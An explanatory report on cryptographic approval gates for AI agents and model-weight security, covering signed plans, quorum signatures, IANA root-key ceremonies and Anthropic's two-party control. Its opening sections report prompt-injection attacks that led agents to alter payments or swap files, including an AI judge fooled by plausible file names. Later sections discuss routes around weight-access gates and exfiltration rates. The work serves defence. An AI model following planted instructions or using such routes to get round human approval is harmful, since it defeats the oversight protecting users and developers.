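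To test whether the design protects the details of an action, the researchers built 85 cases in which the agent was supposed to use a financial tool and planted text was meant to change the values. In one example, an $85 bill payment became a $500 payment to another payee. The attack succeeded in 51.8% of cases with DeepSeek-Chat, 100% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.4% with a reasoning version of GPT-5. It never succeeded when the steps were signed. GPT-5's low rate makes it look safer than it was, because it produced a usable command in only 12 of the 85 cases and followed the attacker in eight of them.

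On a broader set of attacks, signed steps cut the success rate from 69.4% to zero for two models and from 44.4% to 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining successes came from a test in which the attack succeeds if the agent merely mentions a certain hotel in its answer. Signed steps don't prevent this because they restrict only the agent's actions, not what it writes to the user.

The protection made the agent somewhat less useful when there was no attack. In 30 simulated office tasks, the agent fully completed four with the protection and five without it. When the researchers planted instructions in the agent's files, it completed four tasks with the protection and one without. It followed the planted instructions in six tasks without the protection and in none with it. These numbers are too small to estimate the loss of usefulness precisely. The cryptography took less than 1.2 milliseconds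 for a whole plan, but tasks under attack took about 18 times as long because the agent kept stopping and replanning after a refusal.

Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended work such as research and coding, where nobody can list the steps beforehand. Copying or publishing model weights looks better suited to their approach, because people usually know which files they intend to move and where, and they do it rarely enough that they can write down the details each time.

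### When the action isn't known in advance

For requests without a registered hash, Sambrook and Sovio added an AI model as a judge. It compares the user's original instruction with the file's name and size, part of its hash and a few other details, but doesn't see the contents. In 60 trials, the user had asked for a signature on a contract and the attacker tried to substitute a file with an unrelated name. The judge blocked every substitution. When the researchers gave the substitute a name that sounded like a later version of the contract, the judge blocked none of another 60 attempts, and the attack succeeded about as often as it did without a judge.

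Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on the judge for security. Their system asks a person whenever nobody has registered a hash, and they report that this cut the success rate of attacks to zero, from 87% for one model and 100% for another. But no person made a decision in these trials. The malicious requests expired without an answer, which the system treats as a refusal, and in a separate test of legitimate work the test software approved the requests. The results show that the system reliably stops and asks, but not that people would recognise a malicious request, especially one with a plausible file name.

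Ganesan's mandates limit how often people have to decide, because only the actions on a high-risk list need fresh approval. If the agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second mandate must be narrower than the first. An approver who signs a broad mandate still gives the agent broad powers, much as a login does.

Ganesan also assessed the design against five real incidents and expects that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. These judgements are based on published accounts because there is no working system to test. Ganesan and the Huawei researchers both warn that people who receive many requests may start approving them out of habit.

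### Records of who approved what

Some designs document an approval without checking that the action stays within it. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a signed record that travels with a task as one AI agent hands it to another. The record identifies the person who authorised the task and describes the task's purpose in ordinary language. It also states how sensitive the data are, whether the agents may use the network, which session the record belongs to and when it expires. Each agent adds a signed entry about what it intends to do, and each signature also covers all earlier entries, so nobody without the signing key can alter the history unnoticed.

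A service that receives the HDP record can confirm that a person approved, for example, "prepare the model for release". Dalugoda leaves it to other software to determine whether uploading the weights to a public website falls within that purpose. The record also lasts 24 hours by default and can support many actions in the same session, so it resembles a login more than an approval for a single action. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where security matters more.

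The entries are weaker evidence than they may appear. An agent tricked by a planted instruction can add a genuine entry with a misleading description. In the current version, every entry is signed with the same key, which belongs to whoever issued the record, so the signature doesn't show which agent acted. If the agents have direct access to that key, one compromised agent could forge entries for all of them. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version. He has published working code but reports no tests against attacks.

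The other three designs keep records at the point where they allow or refuse an action, which makes it harder for an action to go unrecorded. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype uses an ordinary log that someone with access could edit. Weng and colleagues keep their log in storage that the AI planner can't change. Ganesan's authenticator would sign a record of every approval and refusal and link the records by hashes. Each service would also receive the latest hash, so if an administrator deleted a record, the company's log would no longer match the hashes held by the services.

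## Requiring several key-holders and keeping their keys usable

A single careless or dishonest key-holder can approve a harmful action even when the request is complete and the screen displays it correctly. A company can require more people to sign, but each extra signature depends on another key that somebody may have lost or left at home. The usual compromise is a *quorum*, or m-of-n rule, under which any m of n key-holders can approve an action. The engineer's company might appoint three key-holders and require signatures from any two before it copies the weights.

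### Four ways to require several people

In the simplest method, used in the earlier example, the storage system checks separate signatures against a list of the key-holders' public keys. The stored signatures show whose devices approved the copy. But the requirement for several signatures exists only in the storage system's software and settings, so someone who can edit them can lower the number required or add another key. A programming mistake could also let one person approve alone, for example by counting their main and spare keys as two people.

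*Secret sharing*, in the form invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, divides one private key among several people. For a 2-of-3 rule, it hides the key in a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, as in the earlier Schnorr example, and all arithmetic again uses remainders after division by 11. The software that divides the key picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each person one point on the line 7 + 3u:

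- Person 1 (u = 1) gets 10.
- Person 2 (u = 2) gets 13, which leaves 2.
- Person 3 (u = 3) gets 16, which leaves 5.

Any two points determine the line. Persons 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11). They then subtract the slope from 10 to get the key, 7, which is the line's value at u = 0. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that point. A rule that requires three people uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

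Recombining the shares puts the whole key on one machine. Anyone who controls that machine at that moment can copy the key and sign alone from then on. The signature also doesn't show whose shares were used. Secret sharing therefore suits backups, which people rarely need, better than everyday approvals.

A *threshold signature* lets people sign with their shares without recombining them. It works because Schnorr's answer, s = r + c·x, is a sum that two people can compute in parts. For persons 1 and 2, the private key equals twice the first share minus the second (2·10 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7). Suppose the challenge is 3, as before, and they choose the secret random numbers 1 and 4:

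- Person 1 computes 1 + 3·2·10 = 61, which leaves 6.
- Person 2 computes 4 − 3·2 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11.
- The parts add up to 15, which leaves 4.

The single device in the earlier example also answered 4, so the server can run the same check. Neither person has revealed a share to the other.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a version of FROST for practical use. The signers exchange commitments in the first round and compute their parts of the signature in the second. Each signer uses two random numbers, which prevents an attacker from combining parts of different signing sessions. During setup, one machine can create the key and divide it, or the participants can generate their shares jointly so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

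According to the *FROST Interactive Explainer*, a FROST signature is indistinguishable from an ordinary Schnorr signature, so an existing server can accept it without changes. However, an auditor can't tell which two people signed unless the company keeps a separate log. Ordinary security keys can't be used with FROST because each one generates its own key pair and produces complete signatures.

The fourth method uses a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that stores keys and uses them under set rules. The module contains the whole private key but uses it only after enough people have presented credentials such as smart cards. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, which manages the internet's central registries, applies this method to a signing key at the top of the internet's naming system. IANA's modules require credentials from three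 of seven officers.

| Method | Does the whole private key exist in one place? | Does the record show who approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures | There is no shared key, and each person's own key stays in their device | Yes, through one signature per person |
| Threshold signature | Not if the holders generate their shares jointly | Only if the company logs it separately |
| Shamir secret sharing | Yes, when someone divides the key and whenever people recombine it | Only if the company logs it separately |
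| Quorum inside an HSM | Yes, inside the module | The signature doesn't, but the module's log can if each credential belongs to one person |

Separate signatures look like the best starting point for approving copies or releases of weights, because they work with security keys that companies already buy and they identify the approvers. Threshold signatures have one advantage, which is that nobody can lower the required number of approvers by editing a setting. All four methods depend on an enforcement point that an attacker can't alter.

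### Choosing m and n

A simple calculation shows how each additional required signature affects security and availability. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, each key-holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when an honest request arrives, and what happens to one key is independent of what happens to the others. These percentages are illustrative, not measured.

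Under a 2-of-3 rule, an attacker needs at least two keys. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of controlling exactly two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. The chance of controlling all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which brings the total to about 0.73%. An honest request fails if at least two key-holders are unavailable, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

For any other rule, the chance of a wrongful approval is the sum of

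C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from m to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. An honest request fails when at least n − m + 1 key-holders are unavailable.

| Rule | Wrongful approval is possible | Rightful approval fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

With three key-holders, requiring more of them to approve always makes honest requests fail more often. Under a 3-of-5 rule, fewer honest requests fail and fewer dishonest ones succeed than under 2-of-3, but the company has to equip and train two more people, and every approval takes a third person's time.

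The choice between 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving to 3-of-3 lowers the rate of wrongful approvals by about 0.71 percentage points but raises the rate of failed ones by 24.3 points. If honest and malicious requests were equally common, 3-of-3 would be worthwhile only if a wrongful approval did more than 34 times as much harm as a failed one. With 100 honest requests for every malicious one, it would have to do about 3,400 times as much. Publishing a dangerous model might meet that threshold because nobody can undo it, but a routine copy between two of the company's own servers almost certainly doesn't.

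### Causes that affect several keys at once

The assumption that keys fail independently is the weakest part of this calculation. A firmware flaw could affect every security key of one model. A compromised approval page could show all the key-holders the same false request, and an administrator who can reset everyone's credentials could take over all those credentials. Key-holders may also collude.

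Suppose there is a 1% chance that one shared flaw exposes every key. The chance of a wrongful approval under 2-of-3 becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 ≈ 1.7%

and under 3-of-5 it becomes 1.1%. Without the shared flaw, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cut the risk by a factor of six. With it, the same move removes only about a third, and no number of extra key-holders can bring the risk below 1%. Halving the chance of the shared flaw while keeping the 2-of-3 rule would give 1.2%, almost as good a result as appointing two more people.

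Buying security keys from different manufacturers can reduce the risk of a shared flaw. If a company divides five keys between two manufacturers, one of them must supply at least three, so someone who exploited a flaw in that make alone could satisfy a 3-of-5 rule. The company would need three makes, with no more than two keys of each. The same limit applies to anything else the key-holders share, such as a manager or an office. IANA requires its officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, or to two companies that help run the root.

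A single event can also make all the key-holders unavailable at once. If the chance of that were 1%, legitimate requests would fail 3.8% of the time under a 2-of-3 rule and 1.8% of the time under a 3-of-5 rule.

### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures so that *resolvers*, the servers that look up names for users, can reject forged answers. The signatures form a chain that leads back to one key pair for the top, or *root*, of the system.

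IANA uses the root's private key only at formal meetings called ceremonies, held at two facilities, one in Virginia and one in California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes a usual pattern of four a year. At each one, people use the root key to sign the working keys for a three-month period.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing ceremony. The administrator in charge may enter the ceremony room only with a witness. One person has the combination to the safe containing the hardware security modules, and another has the combination to the safe containing the officers' deposit boxes. Each officer opens a box with a personal key and one held by the administrator, then takes out the smart cards inside. Three officers insert their cards one at a time and must stay while the module is active.

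The smart cards all use the PIN 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds no real protection. Security depends on the locks and on people watching one another.

The participants also check what the key is about to sign, since a device's screen can't give them independent confirmation. A representative of the requesting organisation whom people in the room know can read out the request's hash in person or over a speakerphone. Alternatively, the signing software can verify the request's link to the previous one.

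Outsiders can check much of the process afterwards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides the proposed script for the April 2026 ceremony, the version annotated during it, footage from three cameras, logs from the signing computer and the HSM, and a copy of the computer's operating system. An AI company probably couldn't publish as much about where it stores its weights, but it could give similar records to an auditor.

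Ceremonies often depart from the script. An officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said the April 2025 ceremony was the first with no departures in the officer's two years in the role. IANA's procedure requires staff to document each departure and handle it as an incident. IANA (2026) still reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of root key management with no exceptions.

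The April 2026 agenda allowed four and a half hours for the ceremony. That is practical for an event held four times a year and might suit publishing a model's weights, but it would be far too slow for daily copies or an emergency stop.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, technicians were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. One old lock failed, and its safe would not open. IANA had to reschedule a ceremony for the first time in ten years, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020). Kim Davies, the head of IANA, told participants that the ceremony might move to the Virginia facility, which has a complete set of equipment.

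A locksmith drilled through the safe, which took two days instead of the few hours the organisers had expected. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers, three of them were able to stay for the extra days, exactly the minimum needed for the ceremony. They held it on the evening of 15 February.

The delay did not interrupt DNSSEC because the signatures from this ceremony were for the quarter beginning on 1 April. IANA requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before its signatures come into use, and keeps the following day free as a backup date. One worn part still stopped the ceremony, despite the seven officers and two facilities, because the quorum rule covered only the officers and everyone needed the same safe.

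Two months later, the pandemic kept most of the officers from travelling. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted in their place. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, and IANA did not hold another until February 2021.

For that ceremony, the officers could no longer refuse in person if they saw something wrong. The keys still came from separate people, but ICANN and IANA staff carried out all the steps in the room. An AI company would lose the same independent check if absent key-holders lent their security keys to colleagues. It also couldn't easily copy the solution of signing further ahead, because letting an approval to move weights stay valid for months would defeat the purpose of giving it an expiry time.

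IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if the officers are unavailable and there is no time to reschedule. If staff can't reach either facility, they generate a temporary root key elsewhere. The quorum is therefore a rule that staff can break in an emergency, although they would leave film and damaged boxes behind.

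Some override is hard to avoid, because otherwise losing enough keys would block the system permanently. But the override also limits how much security the quorum provides. If a company requires three signatures to publish a model but lets two administrators reset the list of key-holders, an attacker needs to compromise only those two administrators. Anyone assessing a gate should ask who can use the override and who would notice if they did.

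### Enrolling and replacing key-holders

A new officer at IANA receives two copies of the deposit-box key and tries both in the lock. An AI company could similarly have each key-holder register and test a main security key and a spare, as long as the enforcement point counts the two keys as one person's approval. The company would need to store the spare somewhere else so that a single fire or theft couldn't remove both.

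Key-holders change often. IANA's agendas for 2022 to 2025 list 14 replacements among 21 positions, and its *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a dozen people in reserve. IANA's key-holders are volunteers from the technical community, and no contract obliges them to turn up. Staff at an AI company have contracts, but they also change jobs, and someone who has left may still have a working key.

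When an IANA officer leaves, staff change the lock on the deposit box or give the successor a different box. A company that counts separate signatures can more easily remove a former key-holder by deleting their public key from the list. Revoking a share of a divided key is harder because the former holder could still use a saved copy, so the company has to issue new shares to everyone and make sure the old ones no longer unlock anything.

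IANA has this problem with its backups. It stores encrypted copies of the root key at both facilities and divides the decryption key among seven *recovery key share holders*, none of whom is an officer. Any five of them can reconstruct the decryption key. Each holder keeps a smart card in tamper-evident packaging in a bank deposit box or similar place, and a successor can take over the sealed package. If IANA issues new shares instead, all seven holders must attend.

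The two quorums strike different balances between preventing wrongful approvals and allowing rightful ones. With the illustrative inputs used earlier, a 3-of-7 rule would allow a wrongful approval 0.38% of the time and block a rightful one 0.02% of the time. A 5-of-7 rule would cut wrongful approvals to 0.0006% but block rightful ones 2.6% of the time. The looser rule applies to regular ceremonies, which IANA must hold on schedule and which the safes and witnesses also protect. The stricter rule applies to a rarely needed backup held by people far from any ceremony room.

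Under a 5-of-7 rule, losing two shares leaves only the five required. IANA therefore checks every year that each recovery holder still has their share, and treats a returned share as compromised if nobody can show where it has been. Without such checks, a lost key can go unnoticed until people need it. Because publishing a model is rare, key-holders who control it could practise by approving a harmless test request.

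An attacker who persuades the company to register a "replacement" key gains a vote, so adding a key should require at least as many signatures as the actions it can help approve. If one key is lost under a 3-of-5 rule, the other four key-holders can still supply the three signatures needed to replace it. Under a 3-of-3 rule, only two key-holders can still sign, so the company has to use its override.

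### Changing the root key itself

Replacing the root key takes years because resolvers around the world must have the new public key before signing with the old key stops. IANA planned for a key to last about five years. However, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), the first change came in October 2018 and the second was due in October 2026.

IANA had generated a successor in April 2023 but never put it into service. According to ICANN, an upgrade to new HSMs required another key. IANA generated that key, KSK-2024, in April 2024, took it to the second facility in July and published it in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new key, in case somebody has inserted it fraudulently. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted KSK-2024.

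The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan, though it had heard of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* gives two examples. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered. Another user had a router whose firmware recognised only the old key.

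At the April 2026 ceremony, IANA also produced signatures that would let it reverse the change if something went wrong. It can still return to the old key until it revokes that key on 11 January 2027. It plans to start deleting the old key from its equipment in April 2027.

A company changing a gate's keys can follow the same order. It distributes the new public key, confirms that every enforcement point accepts it, switches over, and only then revokes the old one. With a handful of servers, this needn't take long. A suspected theft leaves less time. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan v3.7* calls for an immediate key change if staff suspect that the private key is compromised or lost. Problems such as absent officers fall into a lower category, with a separate procedure.

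### An election result lost with one key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 election with Helios, an online voting system. Helios encrypted the votes, and three trustees each held part of the key material needed to decrypt the result. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that all three had to take part so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee then lost their private key, so nobody could decrypt the result and the association had to annul the election.

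The encryption had worked as intended. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. In the illustrative calculation, the 3-of-3 rule fails more than a quarter of the time.

The association began a new election at once and decided to require only two of the three trustees to decrypt future results, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The trustee who lost the key resigned. Under the new rule, one lost key will no longer destroy a result, but two trustees acting together can read the votes. Requiring all three trustees and giving each a sealed backup would have preserved the original protection against collusion, but created more copies for someone to steal. IANA does something similar by giving each recovery holder two cards from separately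 generated sets of shares.

The harm was limited because members could vote again. An AI company that encrypted its only copy of a model's weights under a 3-of-3 key, and then lost one share, might have to train the model again. Losing a key that only signs approvals is less serious, since the weights remain readable and the remaining key-holders can register a new key if the company's rules allow it.

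## Keys that guard access to model weights

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of using keys to guard model weights. Its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* called two-party control "necessary" for securing advanced AI and cited other fields where it takes two people with two keys to open something. By May 2025, the company was applying two-party control to its own weights.

### Anthropic's two-party control

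Anthropic describes a system that handles each request in four steps:

1. The employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at that time.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then ends it automatically.

The reason gives the second person something to question. The second person has to respond when the request arrives, so nobody can get a colleague's consent in advance and use it later.

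The time limit protects the weights on days when the employee doesn't need them. Suppose an engineer works with the weights for eight hours on two days a month. If the engineer had permanent permission, an intruder who took over the account could reach the weights at any time in the month's 720 hours. If permission expired after each working day, the intruder could reach them during only 16 hours, or about 2% of the time. Outside those hours, the intruder would have to wait for the engineer's next working day with the weights or submit a request with a reason plausible enough for a colleague to approve. Anthropic hasn't published how long its permissions last.

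When Anthropic announced the measures, it listed two-party authorisation among practices that other security-conscious organisations had already established.

Anthropic's public description doesn't specify how the second person approves a request, or whether the first employee's key signs the request itself or only a login. The colleague might sign the request with a second security key, in which case the storage system could check both signatures before opening the weights. Or the colleague might click a button on an internal web page. Malware that had taken over the colleague's open session could click the same button, and the only evidence of the approval would be a database entry. Anthropic's system therefore shows that a large AI company can ask for a second person's approval each time someone needs the weights, but not that anyone has deployed a quorum of signatures over specific requests.

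The second person also has to pay attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a related kind of approval in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which usually needs its user's approval to run any command that isn't on the user's list of permitted ones. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost every command people see is harmless. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and look more serious, so colleagues may read them more carefully. But a team that makes several routine requests a day could still start approving them without much scrutiny.

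### Changes in 2026

Anthropic has since published two reports on the risks from its models, in February and August, each listing ten security controls for weights. The last column below is based on a summary of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a second approval | Access to weights | Access to weights and "other sensitive resources" | Access to weights |
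| Physical security key | Part of the request | A separate control on logins | A separate control |
| Reason for the request | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time limit | Access expires automatically | Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour | The same hourly rule |
| Details withheld | None marked | A note on this control | Caveats on six of the ten controls |

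In February, the second approval covered other sensitive resources as well as weights. The summary of the August report mentions only weights, but that may be because it is brief, not because the rule narrowed. The later lists leave out the reason and expiry, but they give each control only a sentence or two, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic dropped them. The hourly rule differs from the original time limit because it checks again that the right person is using the account but, as described, doesn't require a colleague to approve again.

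The redactions make the control harder to judge. Anthropic withheld the February note for public safety reasons, and the August report doesn't identify which six controls have caveats. A caveat on two-party control could concern a minor technicality or a large group of accounts that never need a second approval.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. So in 2026, well after two-party control began, some accounts could still enter those systems without asking each time, though entry doesn't necessarily allow them to read the weights. An automated account can't touch a security key or explain a request to a colleague, so a rule written for employees doesn't restrain it. The company has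 to limit what such an account can reach and where it can send data.

Several other controls in the February report restrict even an engineer with a valid approval. The engineer must use a laptop that Anthropic manages and connect from an approved network location. Cloud settings block attempts to write the weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. An engineer who persuaded a colleague to approve access under a false pretext would still need a way to get the files out.

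Limits on outgoing data make that harder because the files are so large. Anthropic describes its weights as running to several terabytes. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the time needed to send them out depends on the permitted rate:

- At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 4.4 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days.
- At 1 megabit per second, it takes about six months.

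These rates are illustrative because Anthropic hasn't published its own. The slower ones would give the security team days or months to notice a theft. By the end of August, the company's computing clusters also blocked all outgoing traffic by default. But staff need exceptions for legitimate transfers, and whoever can grant one has nearly as much power over the weights as the people who approve access.

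Anthropic also has to protect weights outside its own systems, because it offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires these partners to have equivalent security. The measures it lists include approval controls for deploying models and code review by several people, but not a second person's approval for access to weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protection to become harder as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. In October, Anthropic added goals for securing data centres and the machines in them to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), because it is building more of its own data centres.

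### The SL5 draft standard

Anthropic built these protections mainly against attackers weaker than states, and its standard does not cover threats from employees who are entitled to request the weights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is far more demanding and plans for attacks by the most capable states. It takes its name from Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*.

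The draft requires two authorised people for operations on weights, and at least one must be a *custodian*, someone in the highest of five tiers of staff vetting. Staff in all five tiers complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The top two tiers also require interviews with the staff member and their references. Custodians repeat the vetting every 13 months, compared with every 18 months for the lowest tier, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting weak against sophisticated adversaries, and give this as a reason for requiring two people.

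If 20 employees could approve requests and four of them were custodians, requiring at least one custodian in each pair would cut the number of possible pairs from 190 to 70. It would also halt work whenever all four were away. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, but a company with only a few custodians has fewer people to rotate.

The draft allows a company to enforce the rule in either of two ways, without ranking them. In a *multi-party workflow*, software waits for both approvals before it acts. Under *split knowledge*, no one person has everything needed to unlock the weights. For example, two people might each hold a share of the decryption key.

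The two-person rule also applies to the rooms that house the protected network. Anyone other than a custodian needs an escort to enter, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. This guards against someone bypassing the approval software by opening a server.

Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive programming in the *weight enclaves*, the isolated systems with direct access to the weights, so staff would have to test and sign any software for copying weights beforehand. Each enclave must be in a single building. Any transfer that exceeds the enclave's data limit, as most copies of a large model would, has to travel on an encrypted drive. If a courier lost the drive, the weights would stay secret, provided that the decryption key travelled separately.

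No company has to follow the draft. It is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach the security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft this doesn't imply endorsement.

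In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had run workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run models for actual use there soon. It had put less effort into the matching physical security.

### Decryption keys released only to approved hardware

Neither a second approver nor a locked room prevents software on the server from reading weights that lie there unencrypted. A company can store the weights only in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to hardware that proves what it is running. The proof is a form of attestation. A security key attests to its make and model, whereas a server's hardware also attests to its software. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

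1. When the server starts, its hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads.
2. The company's key service sends a nonce. The hardware signs the nonce and the hashes with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only this chip can recover it.
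5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to take part in this exchange directly. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt them, so the server around it would never hold a readable copy. Chips that run a model together would also have to authenticate one another before exchanging data.

Encrypting the weights closes two of the routes around the gate described at the start. A nightly backup job would copy only encrypted files, and an administrator who read the server's disks would get nothing usable without the decryption key.

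AI chips don't yet offer all of this. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, protecting the chip's memory and checking its code depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Commercial manufacturers also don't design their chips to withstand physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to negotiate with manufacturers early. They also recommend testing a sample of delivered chips, for example by checking that each one rejects unsigned code.

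A harder problem is that approved programs can leak the weights when someone combines them. For example, one program might legitimately copy data between two areas of memory, and another might send results to the network. If someone ran them in the wrong order, they could send out the weights even though each program's hash still matched the list. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip attest to the sequence of tasks as well as to the software. Companies could also merge operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak anything, separately or together. That wouldn't require the manufacturer's help, but it might make the software harder to write.

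It is unclear how far Anthropic will take this approach. In February 2026, the company listed a study of using such hardware protection throughout a model's development as a candidate for its most ambitious security research. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), two such projects were under way by April, but this study was not one of them.

Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It guards against an intruder secretly altering or replacing the model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all text passing between its models and other internal systems, and the signatures exposed one rare, harmless fault.

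### What people approve and what machines approve

The key service releases decryption keys automatically, after checking a server's hardware and software against a list that people approved beforehand. This suits running models, because a company that starts hundreds of servers a day could not ask two people to sign for each one.

| | Approval by people | Approval by machine policy |
|---|---|---|
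| What decides the outcome | Whether someone accepts the reason for a request | Whether hardware and software match a list |
| When it happens | When someone asks for access | Whenever a server needs the weights |
| A likely failure | Someone approves without reading | The list includes a program that leaks |
| Where it fits | Copying weights to a new place, publishing them | Everyday running of a model |

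The key service can reliably compare a server's software hash with a list of approved programs, but it can't judge what a new server is for. Any mistake in the list also affects every check. If an attacker gets approval for a program that leaks the weights, every server running it will receive the decryption key, and the service's records will show nothing wrong. Requiring two signatures is therefore more useful for changes to the list than for individual releases of the key. The same applies to the key service's software and the master keys it holds.

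An approver may also think of adding a program to the list as a routine software update, although doing so gives that program access to the weights on every matching server. A useful approval page would show this next to the program's name.

### Keys that guard the use of a model

OpenAI uses hardware-backed credentials for a different purpose, to secure the accounts of people in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The programme gives vetted people fuller use of its models for cybersecurity work. Individual members have had to turn on advanced account security since June 2026, and to use hardware-backed passkeys since September.

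This rule makes it harder for a thief to take over a member's account and use the model for attacks. Each member logs in to their own account without needing a colleague's approval. Members send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers and never receive the weights. A member who intends to misuse the model can still log in, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring to deal with that risk.

An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when a credential is only a string of characters. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. ai.rud.is reports that the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors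 never reached the weights, so they couldn't keep using the model elsewhere.

Outsiders can still copy some of a model's abilities without touching its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes the other model noticeably better at tasks such as programming or hacking. Requiring approval for access to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the transcripts come from ordinary use of the model. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning to make the transcripts less useful for training.

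Anthropic expects that stricter checks on customers and better defences against copying will make stealing model weights more attractive by comparison. A company that tightens logins for its most capable models may therefore also need to protect the weights more strongly.

### Why nobody can take back a public release

Anthropic could end the contractors' access because the model was still running on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who downloaded them could have kept running the model without the company's permission.

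The protections described so far work only when someone has to request access again. Temporary access expires because the storage system rejects the next request, and a server with the wrong software fails because the key service does not release the decryption key. Someone who has already downloaded a copy can use it without contacting either system. The company can remove the files from its website, revoke the key-holders' keys and change the rules for future releases, but none of this affects existing downloads. Even a court order against the original publisher would reach only the copies whose owners the court could identify.

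A company could publish encrypted weights and give the decryption key only to attested hardware. This would preserve some control, but most people wouldn't regard it as a public release, since they couldn't inspect or modify the model freely. The company would also lose that control once someone extracted a readable copy from one of the approved machines.

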